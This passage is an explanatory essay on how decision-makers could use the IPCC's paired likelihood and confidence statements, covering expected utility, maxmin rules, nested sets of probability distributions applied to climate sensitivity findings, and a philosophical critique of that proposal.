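# Using IPCC-style likelihood and confidence statements in decisions, from climate to AI risk

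## What the IPCC's likelihood and confidence terms say, and why standard decision theory cannot use them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. It does no research of its own. Several hundred scientists review published work and write reports on the state of knowledge, and the 195 member governments approve the summaries line by line. Because much of that knowledge is uncertain, the scientists grade their findings in a fixed vocabulary, with a likelihood term for how probable something is and a confidence level for how well supported the finding is. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill asked in *Climate Change Assessments* (2017) how a decision-maker could use both. The same question arises for the organisations that now assess the risks of artificial intelligence and have to choose how to state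 their own uncertainty.

One of the findings they discuss comes from the IPCC's fifth assessment report, which states that in the Northern Hemisphere "1983–2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period of the ...".

The claim underneath is about temperature: no other stretch of thirty years since roughly the year 600 was as warm. "Likely" has an official translation, a probability of 66 to 100 percent. So the authors put the chance that some earlier period was warmer at anything from zero to about a third. Where in the range the probability lies they leave open; 70 percent fits, and so does 95. "Medium confidence" is not a second probability, and a reader should not multiply it by the first one or shave something off the 66 percent to allow for it. It grades the support for the whole judgement that the probability lies between 66 and 100 percent. With better evidence for the same range, the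 bracket would have read "high confidence" and the word "likely" would have stayed as it was. (Likelihood here is simply the IPCC's word for probability. Statisticians use it for something more technical.)

### The two scales

Both scales come from a four-page document, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). It lists seven likelihood terms and permits three more, marked with an asterisk below, that authors had occasionally used in the previous report.

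| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything very likely is also likely, and their edges are deliberately "fuzzy". Mastrandrea and colleagues preferred authors to give a numerical range or a full probability distribution when they had enough information. In practice, as Bradley and colleagues observe, the fifth report mostly used the standard likelihood terms instead. "About as likely as not" means the probability is somewhere near a half, and authors should not use it to say that they do not know.

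Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. An author team first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It then rates the agreement as low, medium or high. That gives nine combinations, and confidence rises with both ratings. No formula turns a combination into a level, so two teams that both find medium evidence and high agreement could choose different levels and still follow the rules. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors to report those two ratings without a confidence level. They also asked authors to reserve "low" and "very low" for areas of major concern and to explain why they included such findings. The published findings are therefore presumably not a representative sample of what climate scientists are unsure about.

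Many findings have a likelihood term but no confidence level. By convention, authors may omit the confidence level if it is high or very high, so "likely" on its own should be read as "likely, with at least high confidence". Readers who don't know this may think the finding about 1983–2012 is more careful than its neighbours because it has a confidence level in brackets, when that level actually means it is less well supported.

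It is less clear whether that finding should have been stated in this form. Mastrandrea and colleagues expected that authors would usually give either a probability or a confidence level. The heads of the working groups were stricter, writing in the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) and the annex printed with it that authors should assign a probability only when confidence is high or very high. By that rule, "likely (medium confidence)" is not allowed. But the note itself also lets authors quantify "when possible" if either the evidence is robust or the agreement is high, and author teams used this latitude. According to Bradley and colleagues, many findings in the fifth report have both a likelihood and a confidence level, and their proposal takes findings in this form as its input.

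### Where the scales came from, and which ones are in use now

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first such guidance in 2000, for the third assessment report. The IPCC (2005) issued shorter notes for the fourth report, and these still attached a number to each confidence level. Under the 2005 notes, the working group on physical science mostly used likelihood, the group on impacts mixed likelihood with confidence, and the group on mitigation used only evidence and agreement. In August 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, published an outside review of the IPCC with six recommendations on uncertainty. One was to stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. A new guidance note that November kept the five words for confidence but, as the IPCC explained, no longer defined them by numbers. This avoided false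 precision but made the scale much harder to use in a calculation. The IPCC chose not to revise the note before its sixth assessment report, whose three main volumes appeared in 2021 and 2022.

The seventh cycle, which began in 2023, also seems to be using the 2010 note. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for participants in a February 2026 workshop on assessment methods, cites the note as the basis for the IPCC's confidence statements. (Jim Skea chairs the IPCC, but the panel has not endorsed the paper.) It also suggests that GRADE, a system from health research for rating the certainty of a body of evidence, could supply more detailed guidance for particular kinds of evidence. It points to *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch and colleagues, 2026), which calls for an updated framework for studies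 of whether climate policies worked. Any revision would now come late for at least one volume, because the IPCC (2026) opened the first draft of the physical science report to expert review from 10 August to 2 October. Governments meeting in Ethiopia in October failed for the sixth time to agree on a timeline for the finished reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

### What expected utility asks for

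The standard theory of rational choice uses utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the person or body deciding, and probabilities, which measure how strongly they expect each outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Utilities are value judgements, so they have to come from society or the policymaker, but a scientific report ought to help with the probabilities.

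Suppose a town learns that a damaging flood in the next ten years is "unlikely (medium confidence)". A flood would cost it 10 million, and a barrier that stops the flood completely costs 2 million. For simplicity, let utility be money. Without the barrier, the town's expected loss is 10 million times the probability of a flood, so the barrier is worth building if that probability is above 20 percent. But "unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 33 percent, which includes values on both sides of 20, so standard decision theory, which requires a single probability, can't determine whether the town should build the barrier.

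The confidence level is even harder to use, because the expected utility calculation includes only probabilities and utilities. Changing "medium confidence" to "very high confidence" doesn't alter any figure in it, so the town might understandably conclude that the confidence level is irrelevant to its decision.

Bayesian decision theory would always give the town an answer, but much of that answer can come from a guess, because the theory requires exactly one probability for every event, however poor the information. It treats these probabilities as the decision maker's own degrees of belief. If the town takes the midpoint of the range, 16.5 percent, its expected loss is 1.65 million and it should not build. If it takes 25 percent, the expected loss is 2.5 million and it should. Both probabilities are compatible with the finding, but scientists supplied neither. Many people think the town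 should choose a probability anyway and act on it. Bradley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Broome, who advises in his writing on climate policy, "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded", and to do your best where firm probabilities are missing. Bradley and colleagues think that a policymaker may reasonably refuse to act on thin information supplemented with guesses, especially when a lot is at stake.

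Broome's side can reply that the town must either build or not build, even if it refuses to name a probability, and that each choice is the one the standard theory would recommend for some probability in the range. The critics therefore need a case where the standard theory gives the wrong answer, or at least one that sensible people would reject, because discomfort with guessing is not enough.

### The coin tossed a thousand times and the coin never tossed

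The usual example, which goes back to Karl Popper, involves two coins. One has been tossed 1,000 times and came up heads about half the time. The other has never been tossed, and nobody knows whether it is fair. What is the probability of heads on the next toss of each?

For the first coin, one-half is a well-supported answer. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either side of the second coin will also answer one-half, so a bet that pays 100 on heads is worth 50 to her on either coin, and she must be indifferent between them. Many people would rather bet on the coin with the record, whether the bet is on heads or on tails. No single probability of heads on the untested coin is consistent with both preferences. Preferring the tested coin for heads means treating heads on the untested coin as less than half probable, and preferring it for tails means the same for tails, but the two probabilities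 have to add up to one. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paradox has the same structure.

In the IPCC's terms, the two coins differ in the amount of evidence, which is one of the two ingredients of confidence. Bradley and colleagues give a variant for the other ingredient, agreement. In one version, a group of coin experts all put the probability of heads at one-half. In the other, half of them are sure of heads and half are sure of tails. Averaging the opinions gives one-half both times, though hardly anyone would trust the two averages equally. Averaging therefore can't bring confidence into the decision, because it reduces the opinions to a single number and loses the difference between the cases.

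A Bayesian would learn differently about the two coins. Ten heads in a row would change her mind a good deal about the untested coin and hardly at all about the tested one. But this difference does not affect a single bet placed today. She can also argue that preferring the tested coin is a mistake, because if you pick heads or tails at random, you win half the time on the untested coin whatever its bias is. That is a good argument about coins, but a weaker one about the town, which faces a flood and cannot pick its side of the bet at random. The example shows that wanting confidence to count is a coherent and definite preference, and that expected utility with one probability cannot represent it, though it does not prove that confidence ought to count.

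### Keeping several distributions at once

When the evidence does not single out one probability distribution, the decision maker can keep a set of distributions. For the tested coin, the set contains little besides one-half. For the untested coin, it may run from 0 to 1. The town's set runs from 0 to 0.33. Economists use the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty about which distribution is right, as opposed to the uncertainty that a single distribution already describes.

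A set brings its own problem. Each distribution in it gives every option an expected utility, and unless one option comes out best under all of them, the town still does not know what to do. The best-known rule for getting from a set to a choice is maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. Value each option by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it, and choose the option for which this lowest value is highest. With C for the set, f for an option and EU_p(f) for the expected utility of f under the distribution p:

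$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} EU_p(f)$$

For the town, in millions:

- Barrier: −2 under every distribution, so its value is −2.
- No barrier: between 0 and −3.3, so its value is −3.3.

Under this rule, the town builds. The rule also explains a preference for betting on the tested coin. Whichever side the bet is on, a bet that pays 100 is worth about 50 on the tested coin and nothing on the untested coin, if the set for the untested coin includes every probability from 0 to 1.

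As that last figure suggests, the problem with the rule is that it depends only on the lowest expected utility in the range. Bradley and colleagues call it arguably too cautious. Other rules take a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities, or of the lowest and the mean. With equal weights on the lowest and highest, going without the barrier is worth −1.65, and the town does not pay for it.

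The recommendation also depends heavily on which probabilities are in the set. If the flood were "very unlikely" (0 to 10 percent), the worst-case expected loss without a barrier would be 1 million, and even under maxmin the town should not build one. If the set included every probability from 0 to 100 percent, under maxmin the town should pay any price up to 10 million for protection against a flood that may be very improbable. These rules can use the probability interval in an IPCC finding, but not the confidence grade attached to it, here "medium confidence".

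The grade could help the town choose the set. Including every distribution that the evidence does not strictly rule out leads to paralysing caution, while including only one leaves the town guessing again. A natural compromise, which Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin explored in 1982, is to make the set just wide enough for the decision maker to be confident that it contains the right distribution. Hill argues that the confidence required depends on the stakes.

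## Turning IPCC findings into nested sets of probability distributions

To choose a set of distributions based on the confidence level, the town in the flood example needs one set for each level. The IPCC does not publish these sets, and two of its findings can appear to conflict even when they are in the same sentence.

### Three findings about climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the pre-industrial atmosphere. The climate would take centuries to settle, so scientists estimate the figure from the warming observed so far, from climates of the distant past and from computer models. In the summary of its fifth report on physical science, the IPCC gave three findings about it:

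- likely between 1.5 and 4.5 °C (high confidence)
- extremely unlikely below 1 °C (high confidence)
- very unlikely above 6 °C (medium confidence)

It gave no best estimate, because the different lines of evidence did not agree on one.

Simple arithmetic with the findings reveals a problem with a sensible-sounding interpretation of the confidence levels. Most readers will probably take the levels as a guide to which temperatures scientists know most about, with good evidence on low and middling values and weaker evidence on very high ones.

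"Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent. If at least 66 percent of the probability lies between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, at most 34 percent is left for all other values, including those above 6 °C. Writing S for climate sensitivity:

$$P(S > 6) \le 1 - P(1.5 \le S \le 4.5) \le 1 - 0.66 = 0.34$$

In the IPCC's vocabulary, a sensitivity above 6 °C is therefore at most "unlikely" (0 to 33 percent, with fuzzy edges). The derivation uses only the rules of probability, so anyone with high confidence in the finding about 1.5 to 4.5 °C should have high confidence in this result too. But the evidence about values above 6 °C was supposed to support only medium confidence.

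Conversely, if the probability of a value above 6 °C is 0 to 10 percent, the probability of 6 °C or less is 90 to 100 percent. That makes 6 °C or less "very likely", with medium confidence. Yet this range includes all the low and middle values about which the IPCC expressed high confidence.

The IPCC could avoid the clash by requiring a single confidence level for all statements about one quantity. The finding about 1.5 to 4.5 °C would then have to drop to medium confidence as well, and authors could no longer report that they know more about some values than about others. Alternatively, the IPCC could declare that a conclusion does not inherit the confidence of the finding it comes from. The 34 percent would then have no confidence level, and neither would anything else a reader calculates from an IPCC finding, such as an estimate of damages.

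A more drastic option is to leave out the confidence level wherever there is a probability, but then readers cannot see how much research supports the probability. For example, the IPCC's 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013 reports all gave the same range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, although the 2013 range rested on much more research than the earlier ones.

### Confidence in a range of probabilities

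The puzzle arises from the natural reading, which attaches confidence to a range of temperatures. Bradley and colleagues instead attach it to a claim about probability, such as "the probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 6 °C is at most 10 percent", because evidence has to support some claim and experts have to agree on one. "At most 33 percent" is a different, weaker claim about the same temperatures. It is true whenever the 10 percent claim is true, so it deserves at least as much confidence.

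The two statements about the upper tail are then compatible. There is medium confidence that the probability is at most 10 percent and high confidence that it is at most 33 percent. People often make similar statements, such as that there is good evidence that the chance is below one in ten and very strong evidence that it is below one in three.

On this view, a team can raise its confidence without new research by widening the probability range, or narrow the range and accept lower confidence. The IPCC bases confidence on evidence and agreement, and both can be stronger for a wider range. A study too crude to distinguish a probability of 5 percent from one of 15 percent may still rule out 50 percent, so it adds to the evidence only for the wider range. Two experts who estimate 5 and 25 percent disagree about whether the probability is below 10 percent but agree that it is below 33 percent.

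Statistical confidence intervals involve a similar trade-off, since a higher confidence level gives a wider range. *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) describes a hypothetical engineer who has data on how often a part of a nuclear reactor fails under extreme conditions. From these data she calculates that the probability of failure is between 0.0002 and 0.0005 at the 95 percent confidence level, and between 0.00005 and 0.00065 at the 99 percent level. If she has no other information, she should be more confident that the probability is below 0.00065 than that it is above 0.0002. The comparison with the IPCC is limited, because her confidence levels come from a statistical procedure, whereas IPCC authors choose theirs by judgement.

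Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, authors judge their confidence before they assign a probability. A team that follows this order strictly has to settle its confidence about "above 6 °C" before it has any probability in mind, so it can give only one confidence level for each temperature range. But some teams working on the fifth report gave less precise findings so they could state higher confidence, though they did not always make this clear to readers.

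### From tiers to nested sets

To connect findings like these with a theory of choice, Bradley and colleagues need a mathematical object that represents both the probability ranges and the confidence levels. They introduce it with a forecast of whether it will rain tomorrow. Because there are only two outcomes, a single number, the probability of rain, specifies the whole probability distribution.

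The forecaster begins with every number from 0 to 1 and sorts them into tiers, from the most plausible to the least. Bradley and colleagues call the result a confidence partition. The forecaster then joins the tiers one at a time, starting with the most plausible, and gets a series of nested sets:

| Tier added | Probabilities of rain in the tier | Set after adding it | Range covered by the set |
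|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 0.4–0.6 | L₀ | 0.4–0.6 |
| P₁ | 0.3–0.4 and 0.6–0.7 | L₁ | 0.3–0.7 |
| P₂ | 0.1–0.3 and 0.7–0.9 | L₂ | 0.1–0.9 |
| P₃ | 0–0.1 and 0.9–1 | L₃ | 0–1 |

In symbols, each set is the union of all the tiers so far:

$$L_i = P_0 \cup P_1 \cup \dots \cup P_i$$

L₀ contains the forecaster's best estimates and has the lowest confidence level. Larger sets have higher levels because the forecaster can be more confident that they include the right distribution. The tiers are only for building the sets. P₁ alone would be a forecast that the probability of rain is either between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.7, which nobody would want to make.

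To report on an event A at a given confidence level, the forecaster looks up the lowest and the highest probability that any distribution in the corresponding set assigns to A:

$$\underline{P}_i(A) = \min_{p \in L_i} p(A), \qquad \overline{P}_i(A) = \max_{p \in L_i} p(A)$$

At L₀, the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6. This falls within the IPCC's range of 33 to 66 percent, so the forecaster can call rain "about as likely as not". At L₁, the range is 0.3 to 0.7, which is slightly too wide for that term. At L₂, the forecaster can still say that the probability is no higher than 0.9. A claim that is true of every distribution in a large set is also true of every distribution in the smaller sets inside it, so anyone who holds a claim with high confidence also holds it with medium confidence.

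Hill proposed the nested sets and calls such a family a confidence ranking. The strict definition requires every set to be closed and convex, meaning that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of any two of its members. Two further conditions are optional. A ranking is centred if its smallest set contains just one distribution, which the decision maker would give as a best estimate if forced to. It is continuous if the sets grow without jumps. Hill's example of a jump is going from 0.3–0.7 at one level straight to 0.1–0.9 at the next, as happens between L₁ and L₂ in the rain example. A scale with five levels inevitably has such jumps. They are not a problem here, because Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, applies the sets to reports like the IPCC's without requiring them to be continuous, closed or convex.

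A single set of distributions would be simpler, but it can't represent different degrees of confidence. Hill shows this with two urns of black and white balls. Someone has drawn twice from one urn and a million times from the other, and half the draws from each were black. She may well put the probability of black at one-half for both urns, but with much less confidence for the urn with two draws. With only one set, she either uses one-half for both urns and loses the difference in confidence, or gives the urn with two draws a wide range, such as 0.01 to 0.99, and loses the judgement that its probability is one-half. Nested sets let her keep both. In the small sets, the probability is one-half for both urns, while in the larger sets it remains one-half only for the urn with a million draws.

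The levels in a confidence ranking are ordinal, so L₂ stands for more confidence than L₁, but no number specifies how much more. Bradley and colleagues consider this a major reason to prefer Hill's sets to other decision models that allow for confidence. Most of those models need a numerical weight for each distribution, which they multiply or add. The IPCC supplies only five words in a fixed order. It could in principle supply numbers, but Bradley and colleagues point out that a person who struggles to name a precise probability will probably struggle just as much to name a precise weight for each of many distributions.

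### The climate sensitivity findings as nested sets

Climate sensitivity can take any value along a scale, so its probability distribution is a curve, and the area under a stretch of the curve is the probability that the true value lies in that stretch. Bradley and colleagues suggest thinking of the IPCC's author team as sorting all possible curves into tiers while debating the evidence. This is a reconstruction. The team did not literally sort curves, but it did have plenty to look at. One figure in the fifth report collects published distributions and ranges for climate sensitivity, with shading for 1.5 to 4.5 °C and lines at 1 and 6 °C to mark the assessed findings.

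Bradley and colleagues work through a toy example with a handful of invented curves. It has four tiers, but they draw only the first two. The most plausible tier, P₀, contains two curves and forms the medium-confidence set. One curve has almost no area above 6 °C, and the other has just under 10 percent of its area there. The probability of a value above 6 °C therefore ranges from 0 to 10 percent, and the finding is "very unlikely (medium confidence)", as in the IPCC's report.

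For high confidence, the set also includes the curves in P₁. Across all the curves in this larger set, the area between 1.5 and 4.5 °C ranges from a little over 60 percent to nearly 100 percent. Bradley and colleagues accept this as roughly "likely", although the official lower limit is 66 percent. Below 1 °C, several curves have no area and the one that leans furthest to the left has 5 percent, so values in that range are "extremely unlikely". Both results match what the IPCC reported with high confidence.

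The same curves also supply probability ranges that the IPCC did not publish:

| Climate sensitivity | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 °C | 0–1% (toy example only) | 0–5% (as the IPCC reported) |
| Above 6 °C | 0–10% (as the IPCC reported) | 0–20% (toy example only) |

(The preprint prints the high-confidence range for values below 1 °C as "0−0.5" in one place. This is a misprint, since its own figures give 0 to 0.05.)

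Quoting the 20 percent as a scientific result would be a mistake, because it is the area above 6 °C under the invented curve with the fattest tail, and a different curve would give a different number. The IPCC's high-confidence findings imply only the limit of 34 percent.

The table has no column for very high confidence because the IPCC made no statement about climate sensitivity at that level. The next tier of curves may be so varied that its ranges would be almost useless, but Bradley and colleagues think policymakers might sometimes want to know even that.

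### Checking findings against each other

Exact probability statements are compatible if a single distribution can satisfy them all. A 70 percent chance of rain and a 40 percent chance of no rain are incompatible because they add up to more than 100 percent. Nested sets extend this test to probability ranges with confidence levels. Several findings about one quantity are consistent if some nested family of sets fits them all. For each finding, every distribution in the set for its confidence level must give a probability within the stated range. If the range is meant to be exact, the probabilities from that set must also reach both ends of it.

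The three findings about climate sensitivity pass. To see that a family can stay within all the stated ranges, two very crude distributions are enough:

| | 1.5–4.5 °C | 4.5–6 °C | Above 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both sets | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| In the high-confidence set only | 70% | 10% | 20% |

Neither distribution has anything below 1 °C, both have at least 66 percent between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and the one in the medium-confidence set has less than 10 percent above 6 °C. (A few more distributions would make the ranges exact.)

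Suppose another chapter had stated, with medium confidence, that climate sensitivity is more likely than not above 4.5 °C. Every distribution in the high-confidence set gives at most 34 percent probability to values outside 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The medium-confidence set lies inside that set, so none of its distributions can put more than half of the probability above 4.5 °C, and one of the two findings would have to change. Exact probability ranges for the same event can conflict in a similar way, such as 0 to 20 percent at medium confidence and 0 to 10 percent at high confidence. The high-confidence set includes every distribution in the medium-confidence set, so its range must be at least as wide.

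The IPCC continued to write findings of this kind in its sixth report. The *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) gives 3 °C as the best estimate of climate sensitivity and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C with high confidence. Its very likely range goes from 2 °C (high confidence) to 5 °C (medium confidence), so the two ends have different confidence levels. A caption in the same report distinguishes ranges from one-sided limits and describes a very likely range as running from 5 to 95 percent, which leaves a 5 percent probability beyond each end.

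A sensitivity above 5 °C therefore has a probability of about 5 percent at most, with medium confidence. The likely range also implies, with high confidence, that this probability is at most 34 percent, or 17 percent if the 34 percent is split evenly between values above and below the range. These statements are consistent in the same way as those in the fifth report. The claim that sensitivity is very likely between 2 and 5 °C has only medium confidence as a whole, because it depends on both ends of the range.

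### Findings about two different things

Many decisions depend on more than one uncertain quantity. Bradley and colleagues consider two groups of IPCC authors, one reporting with high confidence that low rainfall is likely and the other reporting the same for low temperature. A farmer might want to know how likely the two are to occur together.

If low rainfall and low temperature each have a probability of at least 66 percent, the probability of both together can be anywhere from 32 to 100 percent, so the farmer cannot conclude that the combination is likely. The lower bound is the case where each fails to happen with a probability of 34 percent and the two failures never coincide. The nested sets do not narrow this range, because they contain no assumption about how rainfall and temperature are related.

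However, nested sets imply that combining high-confidence findings does not lower confidence, which some people will find hard to accept. Suppose two high-confidence findings, that low rainfall is likely and that low temperature is likely, belong to one family of sets. Every distribution in the high-confidence set then makes low rainfall likely and also makes low temperature likely, so the claim that each is likely has high confidence too. The same would be true of a hundred findings. Someone who takes high confidence to mean "probably correct" will object that a hundred such findings are probably not all correct. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that the implication may seem implausible. Avoiding it would require giving up either the nested sets or the rule that a claim has high confidence whenever it holds throughout the high-confidence set.

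All of this also assumes that the two groups mean the same thing by "high confidence". If they don't, their findings do not belong in the same set. Combining the beliefs of several experts, each with their own levels of confidence, is a separate problem, which Hill (2026) has since taken up in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*.

### What the findings leave open

Bradley and colleagues give a rule for building the sets from the findings. Distributions in the smallest set must satisfy every IPCC finding on the topic, whatever its confidence level. Those in the next larger set must satisfy only the findings at the next confidence level or higher, and so on. For climate sensitivity in the fifth report, distributions in the medium-confidence set must satisfy all three findings, while those in the high-confidence set must satisfy only the two with high confidence.

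But a great many nested families meet these conditions. In the toy example, the high-confidence range for values above 6 °C is 0 to 20 percent. Other families that fit the IPCC's findings equally well would make it 0 to 12 percent or 0 to 34 percent. A user who selects one is in effect adding confidence judgements that the IPCC never made, as Bradley and colleagues acknowledge.

Some judgements are missing because the IPCC does not assess the topic at all, such as whether it will rain in London next week. More often, the IPCC has assessed the topic at only one confidence level. It may state with medium confidence that something is likely without saying how confident it is that it is more likely than not. If the IPCC leaves out the confidence level, the user has to guess whether the finding applies to the high-confidence set or the very-high-confidence set.

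An obvious way to avoid guessing is to include every distribution that the findings don't exclude. The high-confidence set would then contain all distributions with at least 66 percent between 1.5 and 4.5 °C and at most 5 percent below 1 °C. The medium-confidence set would contain those that also have at most 10 percent above 6 °C. But these sets would be full of distributions that no climate scientist would take seriously. The high-confidence set, for example, includes one that puts a third of the probability on a climate sensitivity of 30 °C. The IPCC's findings limit how probable it is that sensitivity exceeds 6 °C, but not by how much it might exceed it. If damages grow steeply with warming, a cautious rule such as maxmin expected utility would base the decision on absurd distributions like this one. At very high confidence, where there are no findings, the set would contain every possible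 distribution.

The toy example avoids this problem because Bradley and colleagues drew curves with sensible tails. A real user would need someone with the relevant expertise to do the same. Bradley and colleagues offer their construction to illustrate how such findings could be used in principle, and they would welcome other ways of filling in the sets or of working directly with incomplete information. For now, the published findings limit which distributions a decision maker can reasonably put into each set, but choosing among those distributions takes additional judgement.

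### Reporting one quantity at two confidence levels

The IPCC could close part of this gap by publishing more of the judgments its authors already hold. Bradley and colleagues found no case where it gave two probability ranges for the same event at different confidence levels. They see no good reason for this unwritten convention, and they suggest reporting, for example, that the chance of climate sensitivity exceeding 6 °C is less than 10 percent with medium confidence and less than 20 percent with high confidence. (The 20 percent is again from the toy example.) With both numbers in the report, users would no longer have to invent the high-confidence limit.

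Authors who report only one confidence level have to decide which one. For example, they might be able to call an event either "likely" with medium confidence or "more likely than not" with high confidence. The 2010 guidance contains no advice on choosing between such statements. The notes for the fourth report contained a warning against trivialising statements to increase their confidence, but they still defined the confidence levels by numbers.

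Bradley and colleagues believe that this choice of confidence level is partly a value judgement. IPCC authors may simply pick the statement they find most informative, but a reader could take its confidence level as the one to use for decisions. How much confidence a decision requires depends on what is at stake and how cautious the people affected want to be, and climate scientists have no special authority on that. Hill makes a similar point about asking experts for a single probability interval. They must weigh being accurate against being informative, and the person who receives the interval can't tell how they did so. If the experts report a whole family of nested sets, they don't have to make that trade-off for anyone else.

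Bradley and colleagues concede that reporting every finding at every confidence level would be too much work. They recommend reporting a second level where the evidence allows it and the result would be informative. In the toy example, this might be useful for values above 6 °C, where the upper limit on the probability rises from 10 to 20 percent. It would be less useful for an event whose probability range hardly changes, or whose high-confidence range is so wide that it excludes almost nothing.

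They also suggest that policymakers take part at the start of an assessment and tell the authors which confidence levels they need. The answers would vary a good deal, since the readers of an IPCC report include national governments deciding how far to cut emissions and local authorities or companies preparing for particular effects of warming. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of the three special reports that followed the fifth assessment, found that IPCC authors' use of confidence terms had kept growing strongly, while critics still considered the distinctions between the framework's scales unclear.

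## What the distributions and the confidence levels stand for

Nested sets show whether findings are consistent with each other, but they work the same way whatever their distributions represent. A distribution might describe chances in the world or the beliefs of a group of scientists, and the meaning of "high confidence" depends on which. A dispute about this reached the journal *Climatic Change* in 2025. It began when Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018) published a short version of the proposal for IPCC authors, *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*. A critical comment, *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, concludes that the IPCC could not apply the proposal coherently. The preprint of the comment is unsigned, but it opens in almost the same words as the announcement of a talk by the philosopher Margherita Harris (2023), *Some Conceptual Problems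 in the IPCC Uncertainty Framework and Where to Go*, so it is presumably hers.

### Distributions as candidate chances

Harris thinks that at most two readings of the proposal make sense. On the first, each distribution is a hypothesis about objective chances, probabilities that belong to the world, like the bias of a coin. One distribution is correct, but the authors do not know which. Their confidence is how strongly they believe that the correct one is in the set.

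For example, someone might be 60 percent sure that an untested coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and 95 percent sure that it is between 0.2 and 0.8. "Medium confidence" and "high confidence" could name bands of such percentages, and every author team could use the same bands. Helgeson and colleagues come close to this reading when they call the likelihoods a "scientific estimate of chances".

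But most climate distributions represent scientists' uncertainty rather than chances. Climate sensitivity has a single true value, and a curve spread over several degrees shows how uncertain scientists are about that value. Some studies estimate it from the warming observed so far. They draw many values for each uncertain input, such as the effect of aerosols, calculate the sensitivity for each draw and plot the results. The input distributions are often openly subjective, and Harris points out that they can strongly affect the final curve.

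The reading fits better where outcomes vary by chance, as with floods or the failure of a reactor part, and Harris allows that the proposal might work there. However, if authors can say how probable each candidate is, a Bayesian will average the candidates into one probability. For the untested coin that would typically be one-half again, so the confidence level would make no difference to a single bet. The reading also turns confidence into a probability, which the IPCC's 2010 guidance rules out.

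### Distributions as degrees of belief

On the second reading, which Harris finds more plausible, each distribution is a set of beliefs that the authors could hold given all the available evidence. More than one set is possible because the evidence does not determine the prior (what to believe before looking at the evidence) or how independent two studies are.

Her practical objection is that authors rarely have such distributions, which require combining all the evidence on a quantity. Steven Sherwood and colleagues made one of the first attempts to do this in 2020, for climate sensitivity. They warned that their calculation used one particular prior, assumed that the lines of evidence were independent and made no allowance for "unknown unknowns". They tested some other assumptions and left more for later work. Yet climate sensitivity is an easy case, with a long history of probabilistic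 estimates and firm physical limits. Authors writing about monsoon or hurricane rainfall have much less to start from.

She also objects that nobody knows how to rank the distributions. Suppose a team has twenty, all compatible with the evidence, which differ in their priors or in their assumptions about independence. Which of them belong in the medium-confidence set? Harris knows of no principled answer in statistics or in the literature on imprecise probabilities. (Gärdenfors and Sahlin's 1982 rule does use a ranking of distributions by reliability, but a rule that takes a ranking as its input does not tell a team how to produce one.)

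This second objection is strong, but it applies to more than nested sets. IPCC authors already turn their ratings of evidence and agreement into a confidence level without a formula. If they can't judge whether a limit of 33 percent is better supported than a limit of 10 percent, it is hard to see how they can judge that either has "medium confidence". Harris may well accept this. In her doctoral thesis, *Conceptualizing uncertainty* (2021), she argues that the existing framework also lacks a valid interpretation of the two terms that is compatible with the IPCC's guidance.

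### Keynes's weight of evidence

Helgeson and colleagues explain confidence as "something like" the weight of evidence, an idea from John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Weight is roughly the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it adds to the weight either way. The coin with a thousand recorded tosses and the untested coin can have the same probability of heads, but the first coin's probability has far more weight behind it. Helgeson and colleagues also count the quality and diversity of the evidence, which Harris says were not part of Keynes's idea.

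She argues that weight cannot distinguish the sets. If every distribution takes account of all the available evidence, the medium-confidence and high-confidence sets rest on the same evidence, so they should have the same weight and the same confidence level. She objects similarly to Hill's claim that his theory gives Keynes's weight a role in choice. In his example, a person can become more confident by giving a less precise probability, without learning anything.

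Authors could make the weight differ by using a small part of the evidence at the lowest confidence level and adding more at each higher level. Harris considers this impractical, and the resulting sets might not be nested. An invented example shows why. Suppose a team initially thinks climate sensitivity is as likely to be below 2 °C as above it. The temperature record turns out to be four times as probable if sensitivity is above 2 °C, so the probability that it is below falls to 1 in 5, or 20 percent. Independent evidence from ancient climates is three times as probable if sensitivity is above 2 °C. With both:

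$$P(S < 2) = \frac{1}{1 + 4 \times 3} = \frac{1}{13} \approx 8\%$$

The estimate has moved from 20 to 8 percent. Nested sets would require the later range to include the earlier one.

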